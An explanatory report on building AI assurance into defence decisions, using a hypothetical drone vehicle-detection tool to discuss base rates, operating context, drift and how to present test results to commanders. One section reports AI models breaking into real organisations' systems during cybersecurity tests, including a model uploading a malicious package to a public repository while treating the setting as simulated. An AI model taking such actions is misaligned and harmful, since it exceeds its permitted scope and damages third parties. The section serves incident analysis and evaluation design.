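# Making AI assurance part of organisational decisions

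## What AI assurance is and whose decisions it serves

AI assurance is the work of gathering evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system and arranging it in an argument, so that other people know how much confidence to place in the system. This definition follows *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide last updated in 2021 by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). Dstl wrote the guide with decision makers in mind, and warns that without enough assurance people risk using a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, after missing benefits it could have brought. Assurance does not guarantee safety or anything else. People also have to revisit it after a system enters service, as the system, its algorithms and its surroundings change.

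The method predates its use on AI. After the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led the UK offshore industry to formally adopt safety cases, as *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recounts. In defence, aviation and healthcare, such documents now tend to inform decisions on whether to approve a system before anyone uses it.

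Definitions of assurance vary slightly. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense, uses "assurance" to mean the grounds for confidence rather than the work of producing them. It calls a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim about the system and have accepted the case for it. Under this definition, even a thoroughly tested system is not assured until the people with a stake in it have accepted the argument.

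### A tool that flags vehicles in drone video

A brigade headquarters, the staff that runs a formation of a few thousand soldiers, might use an image-recognition tool to flag military vehicles in drone video. Small drones send back more video than the analysts can watch, so the tool scans it, draws a box around anything it classes as a tank, a gun or an army truck, and shows the image to an analyst, who confirms or rejects it. Confirmed sightings go onto the map the commander uses when deciding whether to move troops, send out more reconnaissance or order artillery fire. The tool may miss a vehicle, which may lead to the deaths of soldiers in the brigade, or flag a farm lorry, which may lead to civilian deaths if nobody catches the mistake.

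This tool is hypothetical, but Ukraine runs something similar on a far larger scale. The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026, citing Ukrainian defence ministry figures, that an automated detection system analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and can identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. At that rate it misses about three targets in ten, and a commander cannot tell from the detection rate alone how many of the flags are false. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026) announced British access to insights from the Ukrainian platform that holds the training data. A defence source told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that the UK was considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

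A British brigade's tool would come under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), a directive that sets the rules for MOD staff who develop or use AI. The Ministry lists object detection software for surveillance as an example of what the directive covers.

### Evidence, argument and duty

Testing produces evidence. Dstl separates a test, which checks one function against a pass mark, from an evaluation, which combines many tests and trial use into an overall judgement. It also separates verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. If a team runs the drone tool over 10,000 labelled images and counts the vehicles it missed, that count does not yet support any particular use of the tool.

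An *assurance case* is the argument that connects such numbers to a use. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated setting; when the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. For the drone tool the claim might be that version 3 is acceptable for drawing analysts' attention to vehicles over open farmland, in daylight, from one type of drone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a useful list of what should come out at the end:

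- what the system, as configured, can do on the evidence;
- the tasks and conditions to which that claim applies;
- the capability and safety criteria it has met;
- the evidence and assumptions behind the claim;
- the changes or observations that should lead someone to restrict the system or test it again.

Much of this concerns the limits of the claim. Dstl similarly asks assessors to look for evidence against the system as well as for it. It suggests that assessors who find no evidence against the system probably have not looked hard enough.

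*Governance* assigns duties. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes it as the frameworks, processes and structures through which the department meets its objectives and obeys the law. Each part of the MOD now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that processes and routes for raising concerns exist. The officer does not test or certify systems, and local managers remain responsible for most risks. The officer could therefore do the job properly without knowing how often the drone tool mistakes a lorry for a gun carrier, provided that someone with the duty to know does.

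*Compliance* means meeting a written requirement, whether or not anyone learns something new about the risk by doing so. A team may have every form in order for the drone tool and still not know how it performs in snow. It is also possible to know a system well before meeting every requirement. In the cover note to JSP 936, the MOD concedes that many of the supporting tools are still in development, and it asks teams that cannot yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

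*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the planned controls are in place and working. Risk here combines how bad a harm would be with how probable it is. The Ministry of Defence includes the condition that controls are working in its definition, and bases the level of approval on the residual risk. In the brigade, the main control is the analyst who checks each flag. The residual risk of firing on a civilian lorry may look small on paper, and it is small if the analyst really looks, but it is higher if a tired analyst confirms everything at four in the morning. Kapusta and colleagues propose that, alongside the known residual risks, assessors also weigh the risk that comes from understanding the risks poorly.

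A *risk owner* is the named person who has the authority to accept a risk and must answer for it. Under JSP 936, risk owners must judge throughout the life of the system whether the evidence is strong enough for how much people rely on it. Where much remains uncertain, as it may in a fast-changing operation, the Ministry of Defence requires them to understand the uncertainty and tell everyone involved in operating the system about the associated risks.

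### Improving safety, assessing it and demonstrating it

Some confusion about assurance comes from using one word for different kinds of safety work. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, separate three roles. *Ensurance* makes a system or operation safer directly. *Assessment* improves what people know about its safety. *Assurance* demonstrates safety, often to people who did none of the engineering or analysis themselves. (Dstl uses "ensurance" differently, for a guarantee.)

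Retraining the drone tool on winter footage is ensurance, and so is requiring two analysts to confirm every flag near a village. Counting the tool's misses in snow is assessment. Showing the brigade commander, with evidence, how much to rely on the tool in January is assurance. One activity can fill several of these roles. For example, an engineer who tries to prove formally that a design is safe may find bugs, which someone may then fix.

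An activity can appear to demonstrate safety even if it would not have revealed danger. Rae and Alexander observe that regulators typically assume it would have. Suppose the contractor shows the commander twenty clips, all chosen because the tool did well on them. The demonstration would look the same whether the tool was good or poor, so the confidence it creates is *false assurance*, confidence that the work behind it does not justify.

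For Rae and Alexander, the beliefs that count are often those of the people who decide about designs and operations, rather than those of the people who carry out the safety work. If an engineer knows that the tool fails in snow but the commander believes it works there, the engineer has not yet assured anyone of anything. This also gives a fairly hard test for any assurance activity, which is whether a bad result could have changed the decision maker's mind. A good result that confirms what the commander already thought may still be worth having, as long as a bad result was possible.

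### Six decisions and who takes them

Assurance can serve at least six decisions: whether to buy a system, release a version of it to users, deploy it in a particular place, restrict its use, suspend it or withdraw it permanently. Job titles differ between organisations, and in JSP 936 the MOD declines to prescribe roles for every case, so the table gives a typical pattern rather than a rule.

| Decision | Armed force | Public body, such as a police force | AI company |
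|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | The programme's senior responsible owner, with an investment committee for larger or riskier purchases | The chief officer or budget holder | The head of the team that licenses a model or data |
| Release | The team that hands the system over, together with the organisation that takes it on | The system's senior owner | The chief executive or a release committee |
| Deploy here | The commander of the unit | The officer in charge of the operation | The customer, within the company's terms |
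| Restrict | The commander, or a superior who sets limits for all units | The chief officer, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | Policy and safety leads, through terms of use and technical blocks |
| Suspend | The commander, pending review at a higher level | The officer in charge or the chief officer | The lead for safety or security incidents |
| Withdraw | The senior owner of the capability | The chief officer | The chief executive or head of product |

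A larger risk needs a more senior approver, but what the approver needs to know depends more on which decision is being made. An army might release version 3 of the drone tool to all its brigades on the strength of summer trials. The brigade commander still has to decide whether to use it over one valley in January, against an enemy who has started parking guns in barns. The release file may not cover that situation. JSP 936 reflects part of this difference by requiring the receiving organisation's responsible officer to understand and accept the risk of using AI when it passes from development to operational use.

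The buyer decides much of what everyone can find out later. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because the data, the adversary or the operation has changed. The MOD requires staff to monitor performance, but CSIS finds that this requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. If the contract gives the army no access to performance data and no way to retest after an update, a commander deciding whether to suspend the tool has little evidence beyond the analysts' complaints.

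An AI company usually restricts how its tools are used without seeing the operation. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how disputes arise when supplier limits, fast procurement and operational need conflict. Such a dispute could arise over the drone tool if the company forbids targeting and the brigade staff regard a flag on a map as reconnaissance rather than targeting.

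Some decisions are also too small for a committee. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. They decide each time whether to rely on the output, as the brigade's analyst does with each flag. Assurance has to serve these staff too, if only by showing them what kinds of mistake to look for.

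### The argument for building assurance into decisions

The link between evidence and decisions matters more when there is pressure to use AI quickly. In a June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the Ministry of Defence's leaders told staff to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries and promised to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. They warn that rapid investment without such safeguards may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver. More and faster testing would still leave open who reads the results and whether they change any decisions.

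Gledhill and Backhouse, in *Delivering AI at the operational edge*, an article for the consultancy PA Consulting, want technical assurance "woven into the decision-making fabric of organisations", so that decision makers are clear about risks and trade-offs in different operational contexts. This is professional advice, supported by thin evidence. They cite live facial recognition in British policing, where early forecasts put the false positive rate at one in 6,000, but the rate in use was one in 40,000, less than a sixth of the forecast. That gap is a reason to measure systems in use, but it does not show that the way the police organised their assurance explains the lower rate.

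The case for their advice is better set out as an argument with five premises.

1. **Risk depends on context.** The same version of the drone tool may pose a modest risk over empty farmland and a grave one over a road full of refugees. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) makes the general point that assurance has to cover performance across changing operational contexts, and not static test accuracy alone. If risk stayed the same everywhere, one certificate from the factory would do.
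2. **Decision makers can understand the risk if assessors put it well.** A brigade commander need not know how a neural network classifies an image. The commander does need to grasp which vehicles the tool misses, in what conditions, and how sure the assessors are.
3. **The trade-offs are theirs to make.** A lower threshold for flags finds more hidden guns and throws up more farm lorries. An engineer can estimate both effects but has no authority to choose between them on the brigade's behalf.
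4. **The information can reach them.** A finding has to travel from a test team through a contractor, a delivery team and an army headquarters, and arrive in time with its qualifications intact. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) sets the aim that people understand, control and communicate risk "at every level", which is an aim and not a finding.
5. **A separate compliance step does not do this work.** Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board and whose software passes a security team's usual checks, while neither group asks whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, despite a completed safety case, is the best-known British warning of the same kind.

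The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who accepts that risk varies with context but doubts that commanders can follow the evidence has reason to hand the decision to a technical board, or to give commanders only a yes or no. Someone who doubts that the information can be passed on might prefer to place an assessor in the headquarters. Unlike the others, the premise about trade-offs concerns authority, so experiments on the tool cannot settle it.

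The premise about compliance is the easiest to overstate. A compliance step could require evidence about this valley in January and put it in front of the commander, which would mostly answer the objection to compliance. The law firm Burges Salmon reads JSP 936 as intending something close to this, with legal and ethical compliance embedded in assurance rather than run as a separate exercise. The argument therefore needs evidence that compliance steps usually do less than this in practice.

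## Why a test result depends on the operating context

The *operating context* of a system is the task people give it and the users, surroundings, adversaries and constraints involved. Its *operational design domain*, or design domain for short, is the range of conditions engineers designed it for. A *limit of use* is a stated condition outside which the evidence no longer supports using the system. These do not always match. The contractor may have designed the drone tool for open farmland in daylight, while the brigade flies it over a snowy village at dusk. The limit of use that rules this out may be in an annex that nobody at headquarters has read.

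The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system within a given context. It warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its design domain, or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it. Using a system only within its design domain therefore reduces the risk of errors but does not remove it.

### One tool over two valleys

Suppose tests show that the drone tool raises an alert on 95% of scenes that contain a military vehicle and on 2% of scenes that don't. But the commander wants to know how likely it is that a vehicle is really there when the tool raises an alert. That also depends on how common vehicles are in the footage (the base rate). The table covers 100,000 scenes from each of two valleys, one near the front and one far behind it.

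| | Busy valley | Quiet valley |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes with a vehicle | 20% | 0.1% |
| Scenes with a vehicle | 20,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (95% of those) | 19,000 | 95 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 5 |
| Empty scenes | 80,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms (2% of those) | 1,600 | 1,998 |
| All alerts | 20,600 | 2,093 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 92% | about 4.5% |

The last row is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false alarm rate and *b* is the base rate. Both columns describe the same tool with the same test results.

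In the busy valley an alert is good evidence, since only about one in thirteen is false. That error rate is tolerable for deciding where to send another drone but far too high for firing artillery without a further check. In the quiet valley roughly 21 of every 22 alerts are false. If the analyst confirms them all, most of the guns on the commander's map will not exist, and an analyst who has just rejected twenty farm lorries may well reject the one real gun. The tool could still be useful there as a filter, since it cuts 100,000 scenes to about 2,100 and keeps 95 of the 100 vehicles, but the commander would have to treat its alerts as places to check rather than confirmed sightings.

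Alerts are right half the time when about 2% of scenes hold a vehicle. To make an alert in the quiet valley as trustworthy as one in the busy valley, the contractor would have to cut false alarms from one in 50 empty scenes to about one in 12,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, a test team would need about 37,500 independent empty scenes without a single false alarm.

The make-up of the test set can hide this. The Ministry of Defence advises that things rare in the real world may need extra examples in a system's data so that the system learns to classify them. That is sensible for training, but if half the scenes in a test set contain a vehicle, about 98% of the tool's alerts in the test will be right. A contractor could truthfully advertise that figure, though it would be useless for judging how far to trust an alert in either valley.

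The calculation also assumes that the 95% and the 2% stay the same from one valley to the next, but they may not. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not perform well over Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper adds that users can sometimes notice such a drop in performance, but not always. So a commander needs to know both the base rate and whether anyone has measured the error rates in conditions like their own.

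### The rules on context in JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence uses "must" for what its staff are required to do and "should" for recommended good practice, a difference that matters for several of the rules on context. Suppose the contractor first built the drone tool to count lorries on motorways, and the army now wants to use it to find guns.

The delivery team should identify the tool's design domain, including the other digital systems it will work with. The team must define the operating context clearly and communicate it to risk owners and operators. The Ministry of Defence also requires measures that limit what the system does, which may restrict place, time or function. For the drone tool, these might be a map boundary, a daylight-only rule and a block on sending flags straight to the artillery.

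When the MOD buys a civil robot or autonomous system that contains AI, the team must identify the "military delta", meaning the ways in which military conditions go beyond those the maker designed for, and test how far performance drops. For example, military vehicles may hide and their drivers may try to fool the camera, unlike lorries on a motorway. This rule is for robots and autonomous systems, so it may not cover image-recognition software. A more general rule would still require the team to analyse, understand and mitigate any differences between the environment where it tested the AI and the one where the army will use it.

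Performance targets must likewise fit the operating context, and the team must show that the tool meets them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the tool takes over work that analysts did unaided, the team must also consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. The two valleys show how a target can be too loose. The tool would meet a contract target of 95% detection and 2% false alarms in both valleys, but in the quiet valley it would miss a target that at least half of all alerts be right.

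The rules also say that the team must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs it can reasonably expect outside the design domain, such as fog or a thermal camera. The MOD accepts that nobody can feasibly list every such input. It also asks the team to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". For the drone tool, failing safe might mean going blank with a warning, and failing operational might mean continuing to flag what it can. Going blank is safer only if the analysts notice and still have enough people to watch the video themselves.

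When the context of use changes, the MOD requires a new review of how people exercise control and who is responsible and accountable. This review can matter even when the software hasn't changed. If the brigade starts using flags to direct artillery instead of reconnaissance flights, a false alarm that once wasted an hour may now kill a farmer, and a quick check by one analyst may no longer be enough.

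Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that people checked the output of Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems extensively before October 2023, and much less after a change of policy. Cole and Wilkinson note that Israel denies allegations about its use of Lavender. If the reports are right, the human part of the operating context changed, and evidence gathered under the earlier checks no longer applied.

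JSP 936 does not define how large a change must be to count as a change of context. For example, if snow arrives over several weeks, there is no particular day on which the directive requires anyone to reopen the assurance file, so much depends on monitoring.

### Drift, updates and adversaries who adapt

*Drift* is a change in a system's accuracy or behaviour after delivery because the data it receives no longer resemble the data its makers used. The drone tool can drift without any change to its code, for instance when farmers buy a new model of green tractor. Out-of-date data can do similar harm. Cole and Wilkinson report allegations that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on old data, that an AI algorithm had identified the target and that human oversight did not catch the error. If that account is correct, no laboratory test of the algorithm would have revealed the problem, because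 the fault was in the age of the data people gave it.

An update changes the tool itself. Retraining on winter footage may improve results in snow but worsen them in summer, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires testing of both old and new behaviour after an update.

An adversary can deliberately make a tool perform worse than it did in testing, and the damage may be hard to see. Suppose the enemy in the busy valley drapes nets over its vehicles, so that the tool catches 60% of them instead of 95%, although a careful analyst could still pick them out. In 100,000 scenes, the tool now gives 12,000 correct alerts and the same 1,600 false ones, so 88% of its alerts are right, down from 92%. An officer who monitors the tool by checking its alerts would hardly notice the change, but missed vehicles have risen from 1,000 to 8,000. The total number of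 alerts has also fallen by a third, which staff might take as a sign that the enemy is withdrawing. To find the problem, someone has to look at scenes the tool did not flag. A sample of 100 of those scenes would contain about nine vehicles, compared with one before the nets went up.

This kind of checking takes analysts' time, access to stored footage and usually the contractor's help. JSP 936 requires MOD staff to monitor both the operating environment and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate. It is weaker on contracts, whose conditions "should consider" support throughout the system's life, including access to data, algorithms and models. CSIS found that concrete contract terms omit the duty to monitor, and warns that without funding this work will depend on goodwill rather than obligation. The army could then fail to meet its own directive even if the supplier met its contract in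 full.

CSIS proposes that contracts reserve money for monitoring, evaluation and retraining. Contracts would also specify in advance who decides whether to retrain and what triggers that decision, such as signs of drift, incident reports from operators or a marked change in the environment. Because full requalification after every update would take too long, CSIS would keep it for material changes, such as a new architecture, domain or risk profile. Routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same domain, would take a faster route. This distinction is useful but will cause arguments, because winter footage of the same valley is fresh data and arguably also a new domain. The proposal is based on an analysis of policies and contracts, not on a comparison of systems with and without such clauses.

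American rules have similar gaps. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* criticises Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, for not specifying which model updates are "substantial" enough to need revalidation, or how often to re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* finds that AI controls often exist in principle but do not consistently appear in the guidance that programme staff follow, so the government must already know what to ask for. Kapusta and colleagues would have each programme write an assurance plan before the contract is signed, setting out how it will maintain assurance once the system is in operation.

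### Letting commanders set the time and place

An operating context can change overnight, too fast for contracts and test plans that take months. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an AI decision-support system, and prepare those forces to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Probasco and colleagues, who make the same case in more detail, compare this to rules of engagement and weapons postures, which commanders already use to loosen or tighten limits on their troops as the situation develops. They want every deployment to be reversible, and commanders to adjust or end it when changes on the ground would affect the AI's performance.

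An order of this kind for the drone tool might read as follows:

- **Place and time:** the northern valley, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset.
- **Permitted use:** directing reconnaissance, with an analyst checking every flag.
- **Suspension:** when snow covers most of the ground, after any software update until the brigade has repeated a short test, or if a daily sample of 100 unflagged scenes contains more than four vehicles.

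The criteria would also have to cover whether the unit is ready to use the system. Probasco and colleagues recommend certifying units frequently or even continuously, logging how the system performs, and sharing those logs with data scientists or evaluation specialists who can judge whether its continued use is justified.

The proposal gives the decision to a commander who knows the valley and the mission. Neither publication tests it against the alternatives, and the comparison with rules of engagement is weak in one respect. A soldier can usually tell whether a condition in the rules holds, but nobody can see a fall in detection from 95% to 60% without sampling. The commander may not know that snow matters until an assessor says so. A commander who badly needs targets also has a reason to interpret the criteria loosely. Setting the time and place locally therefore works best within outer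 limits supplied with the evidence, which the commander may narrow freely but cannot widen alone.

### A test that was connected to the internet

People can also set a sensible limit and be wrong about whether they are inside it. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, discovered that some of them had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises.

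To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the cyber safeguards it puts on released versions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, so containment was in effect a limit on how the models could be used. Carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. The earliest of the four known incidents took place in January, and Anthropic began its review in late July.

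Anthropic first attributed the break-ins mainly to the false information about the setting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) revised this explanation in September after closer study. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while its written reasoning kept describing the internet around it as simulated. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

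The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mentioned the possibility more often, but its actions did not change significantly. When they stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by that route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The wrong assumption about context explains how the models came to be near real systems, but only part of why they carried on. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anyone setting a limit of use should check from outside the model that the condition holds, because the model's own account of where it was did not give reliable warning.

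Anthropic's earlier tests did not include a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its scope. The company has since added one. The new test is limited because it is a simulation, so a model that treats it as one is correct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

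### Whether a general-purpose model has a context

The argument so far assumes that somebody can write the context down. A sceptic could accept this for a vehicle detector but not for a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots. Staff can use such a model to summarise a report, translate a letter or suggest a plan of attack, and whatever the assessors test, the next user may ask for something else. A stated design domain would therefore either cover any text or exclude most of the uses that make the model worth having.

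Probasco and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with using language models for decision support, provided that the models are used only for a defined set of tasks and tested on them. They worry about products that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate plans and send commands to vehicles. Unless such a system has clear boundaries, they expect operators to use it for tasks it has not been validated for.

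On this view, the organisation limits how the model is used, and the model itself can be as general as the organisation likes. An army could assess a language model for summarising English patrol reports for a staff officer who also has the originals. Assessors could have the model summarise 500 recent reports from the same theatre and count the summaries that left out an enemy sighting. Their result would depend on context, as the drone tool's does, and would provide no evidence about how well the model drafts a plan of attack.

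Limiting what a tool is used for works well where the limits hold. An interface can enforce a limit by accepting only patrol reports, but a memo asking staff to use good judgement mostly does not. JSP 936 excludes common office tools where the risk from the resulting material is low, but an officer can paste a patrol report into an office assistant as easily as a leave request. Thomas reports that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents, which suggests that it would be hard to find out whether staff were keeping to a written limit.

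The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record a discussion about refreshing the ministry's AI strategy. The head of the ministry's AI and autonomy unit pointed to how much had changed since 2022, including the arrival of ChatGPT.

No test can show that a general-purpose model is dependable for every task it might be given. Tests can provide much better support for a claim about one task, provided the organisation can restrict the model to that task. If it can't, staff will sometimes rely on output that no assessor has examined, and their main protection is an independent source to check it against. JSP 936 recommends identifying such sources whenever an AI system gives an operator advice.

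## How a technical finding becomes a statement a decision maker can act on

A test team reports on a tool, but a commander has to decide what to do in a particular valley on a particular day. Someone has to turn the report into a few sentences that bear on that decision, because a commander with ten other things to settle will not read the test data. A statement the commander can act on should contain:

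1. the decision it bears on, such as whether to use the drone tool over the northern valley in January;
2. the claim, meaning what the evidence shows the tool can do there;
3. the limits of use;
4. the failure most likely to matter, and what would follow from it;
5. how confident the assessors are, and why;
6. the available controls, such as a second analyst or a second sighting;
7. what would change the judgement, such as a software update or the first snow.

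If the assessors leave out the limits, the commander has to guess them. If they leave out the controls, the commander seems to have only two choices, using the tool or refusing it, when the best option may be to use it and get a second sighting before firing. If they leave out what would change the judgement, a statement from July looks just as valid in January.

### From 300 clean trials to advice for the commander

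Suppose the contractor runs 300 trials of the drone tool in the busy valley in summer. In each trial, an analyst checks one flag, and the test team later finds out what was there. The team records a critical failure if the analyst confirms a flag where there was no military vehicle. No critical failures occur in the 300 trials.

A run of 300 trials without a failure suggests that the failure rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 74% if the true rate is one in 1,000, and about 22% if it is one in 200. At one in 100 it falls to about 5%, so engineers conventionally take one in 100 as the upper bound at 95% confidence. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule gave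 the 37,500 empty scenes that a test team would need for the quiet valley.

So the trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 flags. If the analysts check 200 flags a day, that would average up to two false targets a day for 50 days. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower.

The ceiling also holds only if the trials resemble actual use. In the busy valley, about 92% of flags are right, so only about 23 of the 300 flags could have led the analyst into this mistake. Rejecting all 23 is still consistent with confirming up to about 12% of false flags. In the quiet valley, about 9,550 of every 10,000 flags are false. If the analyst confirmed 12% of those, more than 1,100 false targets would go onto the map, rather than 100. The trials would also be weaker evidence if they were not independent, for instance if most of the flags came from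 the same few vehicles on one sunny afternoon.

The engineer might write:

> No critical failures in 300 independent trials. Upper bound on failure rate: 1.0% per checked flag (95% confidence, one-sided).

The commander needs something more like this:

> You are deciding whether to use version 3 over the busy valley this month. It finds about 19 in 20 scenes that contain a military vehicle, in daylight, without snow and with an analyst checking every flag. No checked flag put a false target on the map in 300 summer trials in this valley, but we cannot rule out that one in 100 would, which is about two a day at your present rate. A false target could waste a reconnaissance flight, or lead to civilian deaths if the artillery fired on it. A second sighting before firing would guard against those deaths. We have no evidence of how version 3 performs in snow or over the quiet valley. We should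 review this advice with you after a software update, when snow arrives, or if you find more than 20 false targets in a week.

The last figure comes from the same calculation. At a failure rate of 1%, the brigade would average 14 false targets a week and see more than 20 in only about one week in 20. A week with more than 20 would therefore be a reason to doubt the 1% rate.

The commander's version is much longer because the engineer's sentence covers only the confidence and part of the claim. The commander's version leaves out "upper bound", but "we cannot rule out" means much the same. "The tool is 99% reliable" would be shorter but wrong, because the tool also misses about one in 20 scenes that contain a vehicle.

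The assessor also has to choose whether to report the probability of a false target for one flag or for a whole day. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for UK intelligence analysts, gives them a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines a "remote chance" as anything up to about 5% and "highly likely" as roughly 80% to 90%. At a failure rate of 1%, there is a remote chance that any one flag will produce a false target. Over a day of 200 flags, the chance of at least one false target is 87%, which makes it highly likely. Both descriptions are correct, but the commander needs the daily one because they use the whole day's map.

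### What the existing formats keep and lose

Assessors can also use ready-made formats. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses several for executives who decide whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes a system card for agencies that buy AI. Powell and Oswald wrote the report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the UK's Alan Turing Institute. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports independently on how major military systems perform in realistic trials.

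| Format | What it keeps | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed judgement ("sentencing statement") | An assessor's conclusion, reasons and remaining doubts | The size of the risk |
| One-page safety case | The main claims and how they fit together | Weak points lower in the argument |
| Probability plot | The range of possible harm, including rare disasters | The source of the curve, the limits of use and the controls |
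| System card | Permitted and prohibited uses, suppliers, test results, review dates | A judgement about the operation at hand |
| Risk matrix | Rough likelihood and severity, easy to compare | The amount of evidence, and differences within a band |
| US operational test report | Performance with trained operators in realistic conditions | Conditions that arise after the decision it was timed for |

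The *sentencing statement* is an idea from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the assessor judges that the system satisfies the claim and explains why. The assessor confirms that they understand the system and the decision, have followed the reasoning from evidence to claim, have looked for doubts and biases, and know what evidence could prove them wrong. Unlike a chart, this makes one person answerable for the judgement. But the assessor could complete the statement without giving a number. The sample claim is that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber-risk", and an executive cannot tell from this how much risk the assessor would accept. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the claim to come with a definition of "unacceptable", such as more than a stated probability of losing a stated sum of money or number of lives.

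A *one-page safety case* keeps the outline of the argument, and its main danger is that readers will think the whole is as strong as its parts. Barrett and colleagues studied a seven-part fragment of a safety case about whether a model could help with new kinds of cyberattack. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. If an assessor is only 95% confident in each of seven parts, the combined confidence is about 70%. When they gave the parts invented confidences of between 60% and 90% as an illustration, the total was 17%. These figures assume that the parts are independent and that all of them must hold. Several separate arguments for the same claim could raise the total, but a one-page case should still at least mark its weakest part.

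Barrett and colleagues prefer to show the executive a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. The numerical confidence is low in their mock-up, and they expect an executive to ask why. They also recommend plots of the probability of each level of harm, but concede that they could not produce one for cyber misuse from their own analysis.

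The drone trials could produce a plot only if the assessors also assumed how likely each failure rate was before the trials. If they considered every rate from zero to 100% equally likely, 300 clean trials would give a curve with a mean of about 0.3% and 95% of its area below 1%. The curve would be the same if the 300 clean trials had taken place in the wrong valley.

A *risk matrix* doesn't show how much evidence is behind a score. Compare a tool with no failures in 300 trials and a tool with 300 failures in 30,000. If the assessor scores both cautiously, at 1%, they land in the same cell. But the second tool's failure rate is fairly well settled, while another 3,000 trials without a failure would cut the upper bound on the first tool's rate from 1% to about 0.1%. A single band from 0.1% to 1% would also cover both 10 and 100 failures in 10,000 uses. A matrix is still a quick way to pick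 out which of forty risks deserve a proper statement.

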